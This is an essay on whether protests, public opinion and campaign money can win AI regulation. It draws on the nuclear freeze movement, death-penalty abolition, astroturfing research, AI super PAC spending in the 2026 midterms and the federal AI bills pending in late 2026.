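Protest has to take effort or involve risk to be informative, because otherwise the mildly interested join in too. If people can object with one click, a mayor learns little from thousands of clicks. At the other extreme, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when many expected the East German police to shoot. Lohmann later used the same reasoning to explain how these marches undermined the regime. They showed that ordinary citizens, and not just known dissidents, had had enough.

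Tilly and Lohmann disagree about the effect of commitment. A hunger strike outside an AI company shows strong commitment, but an official following Lohmann's reasoning would classify the strikers as extremists and discount their protest. The Belgian result partly reconciles the two views, because commitment made politicians take the issue more seriously without winning their agreement.

PauseAI's marches are united and peaceful, but they are small, and a minister could assume that most of the marchers would have come regardless of recent events. The minister might learn more from twenty electricians who had never attended a protest than from another two hundred PauseAI members. Emails sent through PauseAI's online tool, by contrast, take almost no effort to send, so a representative would learn more from a handwritten letter about a constituent's own job.

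### Whether funding discredits support

Astroturfing is presenting an organised, funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) traces the name to Senator Lloyd Bentsen, who received a flood of letters in 1985 opposing higher alcohol taxes. He supposedly said that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass.

Experiments suggest that being caught astroturfing damages an organisation's reputation. Lock and Seele found that people barely trusted an astroturfing organisation, and trusted it even less if they thought the practice was common. Walker and Le, in *Poisoning the Well*, argue that the damage may spread to advocacy groups that were not involved in the deception.

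Leicht fears the same for AI safety. He argues that politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as evidence of a much wider mood, rather than for their votes. If politicians learn that donors created the movement, it loses its value as evidence, and they may start to doubt genuine support as well.

Leicht's main example began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Leicht gives much of the credit to popular opposition voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He argues that the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to this opposition because it was plainly genuine. PauseAI had also campaigned against the moratorium, but its role was too small for anyone to portray the opposition as its work.

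The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium is weaker evidence of grass-roots influence than it appears. Even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, to defend their states' power to make laws, so the Senate was responding to officials as well as to the grass roots.

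Lohmann's model supports part of Leicht's argument. If a donor pays for the coaches, marching costs less, so a crowd of a given size is weaker evidence of what the public thinks. But a politician in the model subtracts only the people the organisers brought and still counts everyone else. Leicht's argument requires that politicians cannot tell the two groups apart, or do not try. That may happen when they have only a pile of similar emails to go on, but they can also look at polls and elections. A secret ballot is hard to astroturf, because a donor can pay for advertisements but cannot cast anyone's vote. In November 2026, voters sided against developers in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, and a politician could see that opposition without knowing who had run the campaigns.

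Organising people is also different from deceiving others about who organised them. PauseAI campaigns under its own name and publishes its aims. Leicht may still be right that officials who already distrust its donors won't care about the distinction. But those officials are the most likely to use an accusation of astroturfing as an excuse, and they may find another excuse without it.

### The nuclear freeze

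Opponents made a similar accusation against the campaign for a nuclear freeze, the one that most resembles the campaign for a pause. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, thought experts had lost the public by arguing over the details of individual missiles, so in 1980 she wrote a simple proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

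The idea of a nuclear freeze spread through local votes. In November 1980 it won 59% of the vote in three districts of western Massachusetts, and did well even in towns that voted for Ronald Reagan. Up to a million people marched through New York in June 1982. By that November, nine of the ten states that had voted on a freeze had approved it, although Reagan had claimed that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating its supporters. The FBI reported in 1983 that the Soviet Union did not control the movement.

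In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. It had no legal force, and the House approved money for the new MX missile the same month. The Senate rejected a freeze that October. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan. Polls had put support for a freeze at about 70%, but many supporters evidently cared more about something else when they voted.

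Neither country froze its arsenal. But Reagan, who had begun his presidency with a huge arms build-up, opened talks on reducing long-range weapons in 1982. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. Other historians emphasise Reagan's own horror of nuclear war and Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, when the American movement was already fading.

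The freeze movement most likely made it politically damaging for Reagan to appear uninterested in arms control, but left him free to decide what to do about it. In March 1983 he offered voters a different answer to the fear of nuclear war, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. A movement for an AI pause could likewise push a president into talks with China but leave the president to choose what to ask for. The freeze should therefore encourage experts who would be content with some restraint, but not those who think only a complete halt will do.

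### Abolishing the death penalty

Politicians have sometimes made large and lasting changes that most voters opposed. The British Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965 and made abolition permanent in 1969, although polls showed large majorities for hanging. Party leaders let MPs vote as they liked. Many had been shaken by cases such as that of Timothy Evans, whom the state hanged in 1950 for a murder his neighbour had probably committed.

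François Mitterrand told French television viewers in March 1981 that he opposed the death penalty and knew that most of them disagreed. They elected him president two months later. That September his justice minister, Robert Badinter, won the National Assembly's approval for abolition by 363 votes to 117, while a poll found 62% of the public in favour of keeping the death penalty. Voters had elected Mitterrand for other reasons, and he used the authority they gave him to override their opinion on this issue.

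Public opinion took a long time to follow. Support for the death penalty in the British Social Attitudes survey first fell below half in 2014. Recent polls in France have found that about half of the public wants it back. Neither country has restored it. Britain's Parliament again rejected bringing back hanging in 1983, just after Margaret Thatcher, who supported it, had won a majority of 144 seats.

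A similar attempt to end executions without public pressure failed in the United States. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force. Support for executions rose in the polls within months, 35 states passed new laws, and in 1976 the Court allowed executions to resume.

Public opinion opposed abolition in Britain and France and was more evenly divided in the United States when the Court ruled, so it does not by itself explain the difference. American state politicians could win votes by restoring executions and had the power to do so. In Britain and France only the national parliament could restore them, and the main parties contained enough opponents of the death penalty to prevent that. Voters rarely chose a government on this issue. No industry lost money from abolition, so nobody paid for a long campaign to reverse it. International treaties, and in France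 a constitutional amendment in 2007, later made reversal even harder.

By these standards, AI rules have mixed prospects. They start with more public support than the abolition of hanging did, and most voters would not punish a politician for passing them quietly. But AI companies have a lot to lose and enough money to fight for years. The rules will also need revision as the technology changes, giving lobbyists another chance each time, whereas Parliament needed to abolish hanging only once. Testing requirements that companies can accept might survive without much public attention. A pause would cost companies more each year it lasted, so it would need either determined voters or a treaty to protect it. President Biden's executive order on AI had neither form of protection, and his successor cancelled it.

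### Money in the 2026 elections

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which rival groups spent heavily over AI. NDTV Profit reports the main figures. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, give further details of the donors:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
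| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Donors include | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, other AI safety advocates | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races not yet called |
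| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that candidates backed by a similar group, funded by the cryptocurrency industry, won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge calculated in late October that just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

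They spent far more on one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, lost in June despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Stan reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters chose another supporter of regulation, though Leading the Future could still claim to have punished a regulator. OpenAI employees were angry about the race, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million.

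Candidates did not always side with the donors whose money helped their campaigns. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that its donors opposed. Spending can still get donors heard, which NDTV Profit points out helps most when they want to block or weaken a bill. A federal AI law has to pass both chambers of Congress, and usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

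Democrats won control of both chambers, and supporters of regulation quickly claimed the result as a victory. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won in Texas and Ohio after campaigning against data centres. It also cites a Republican lobbyist who said her party's message about beating China had not resonated. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, the Republican Senate candidate, whom her opponent had called "Data Center Darline", lost despite $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future.

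These candidates were also Democrats in a very good year for Democrats. In Fortune's count of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. If AI had decided those races, Public First's Republicans should have had some protection. Their losses suggest that people were mostly voting by party. The Cato Institute adds that voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi who called AI and data centres a major factor were more likely to choose the Democrat, but people who already disliked the Republicans may have been more willing to list another reason. A fairer test would be whether Democrats who campaigned on AI gained more on the party's 2024 vote than Democrats in similar districts who did not.

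Politicians may act on the result before anyone runs that test. Wouters and Walgrave argue that it hardly matters whether voters would punish a representative, as long as the representative thinks they would. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters' views on AI more than the industry's money. If they do, the election could strengthen the case for regulation even if AI changed very few votes.

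However, the election is poor evidence for or against a mass movement, because executives and investors from rival AI companies paid for much of both networks' work. Politicians can learn from Public First's money how much its donors care about regulation, but very little about how much voters do. The local campaigns against data centres, which won with far less money, are better evidence of what an organised public can do.

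### Bills and promises

Politicians proposed a great deal in the autumn of 2026 and passed very little. Besides the Sanders and Casar bill, Transformer described three major proposals in Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
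- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to come into force.

Trump preferred voluntary commitments, which AI companies signed with him on 29 September. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

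The commitments came three weeks after Coxon's resignation, so public attention may have sped them up. The companies also had their own reason to sign, since a promise they help write is easier to live with than a law. Culpepper's theory would predict this kind of concession, where politicians respond to a loud public demand for action and leave experts and companies to settle the details quietly. Outside auditors could still make AI safer if the standards are strict and the results are public. But a company that finds the standards too strict can stop cooperating, and voters who have heard that the problem is being dealt with may not notice.

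Trump still has his veto despite the Democrats' victory, so a binding law before 2029 will almost certainly need either his signature or many Republican votes. Supporters of regulation therefore have a practical reason to keep the issue from becoming a Democratic one. The Senate's 2025 vote on the moratorium showed that Republicans would break with the AI industry when their own governors and voters objected, but that vote kept existing laws in place, and no comparable group of Republicans has yet voted for a new one.
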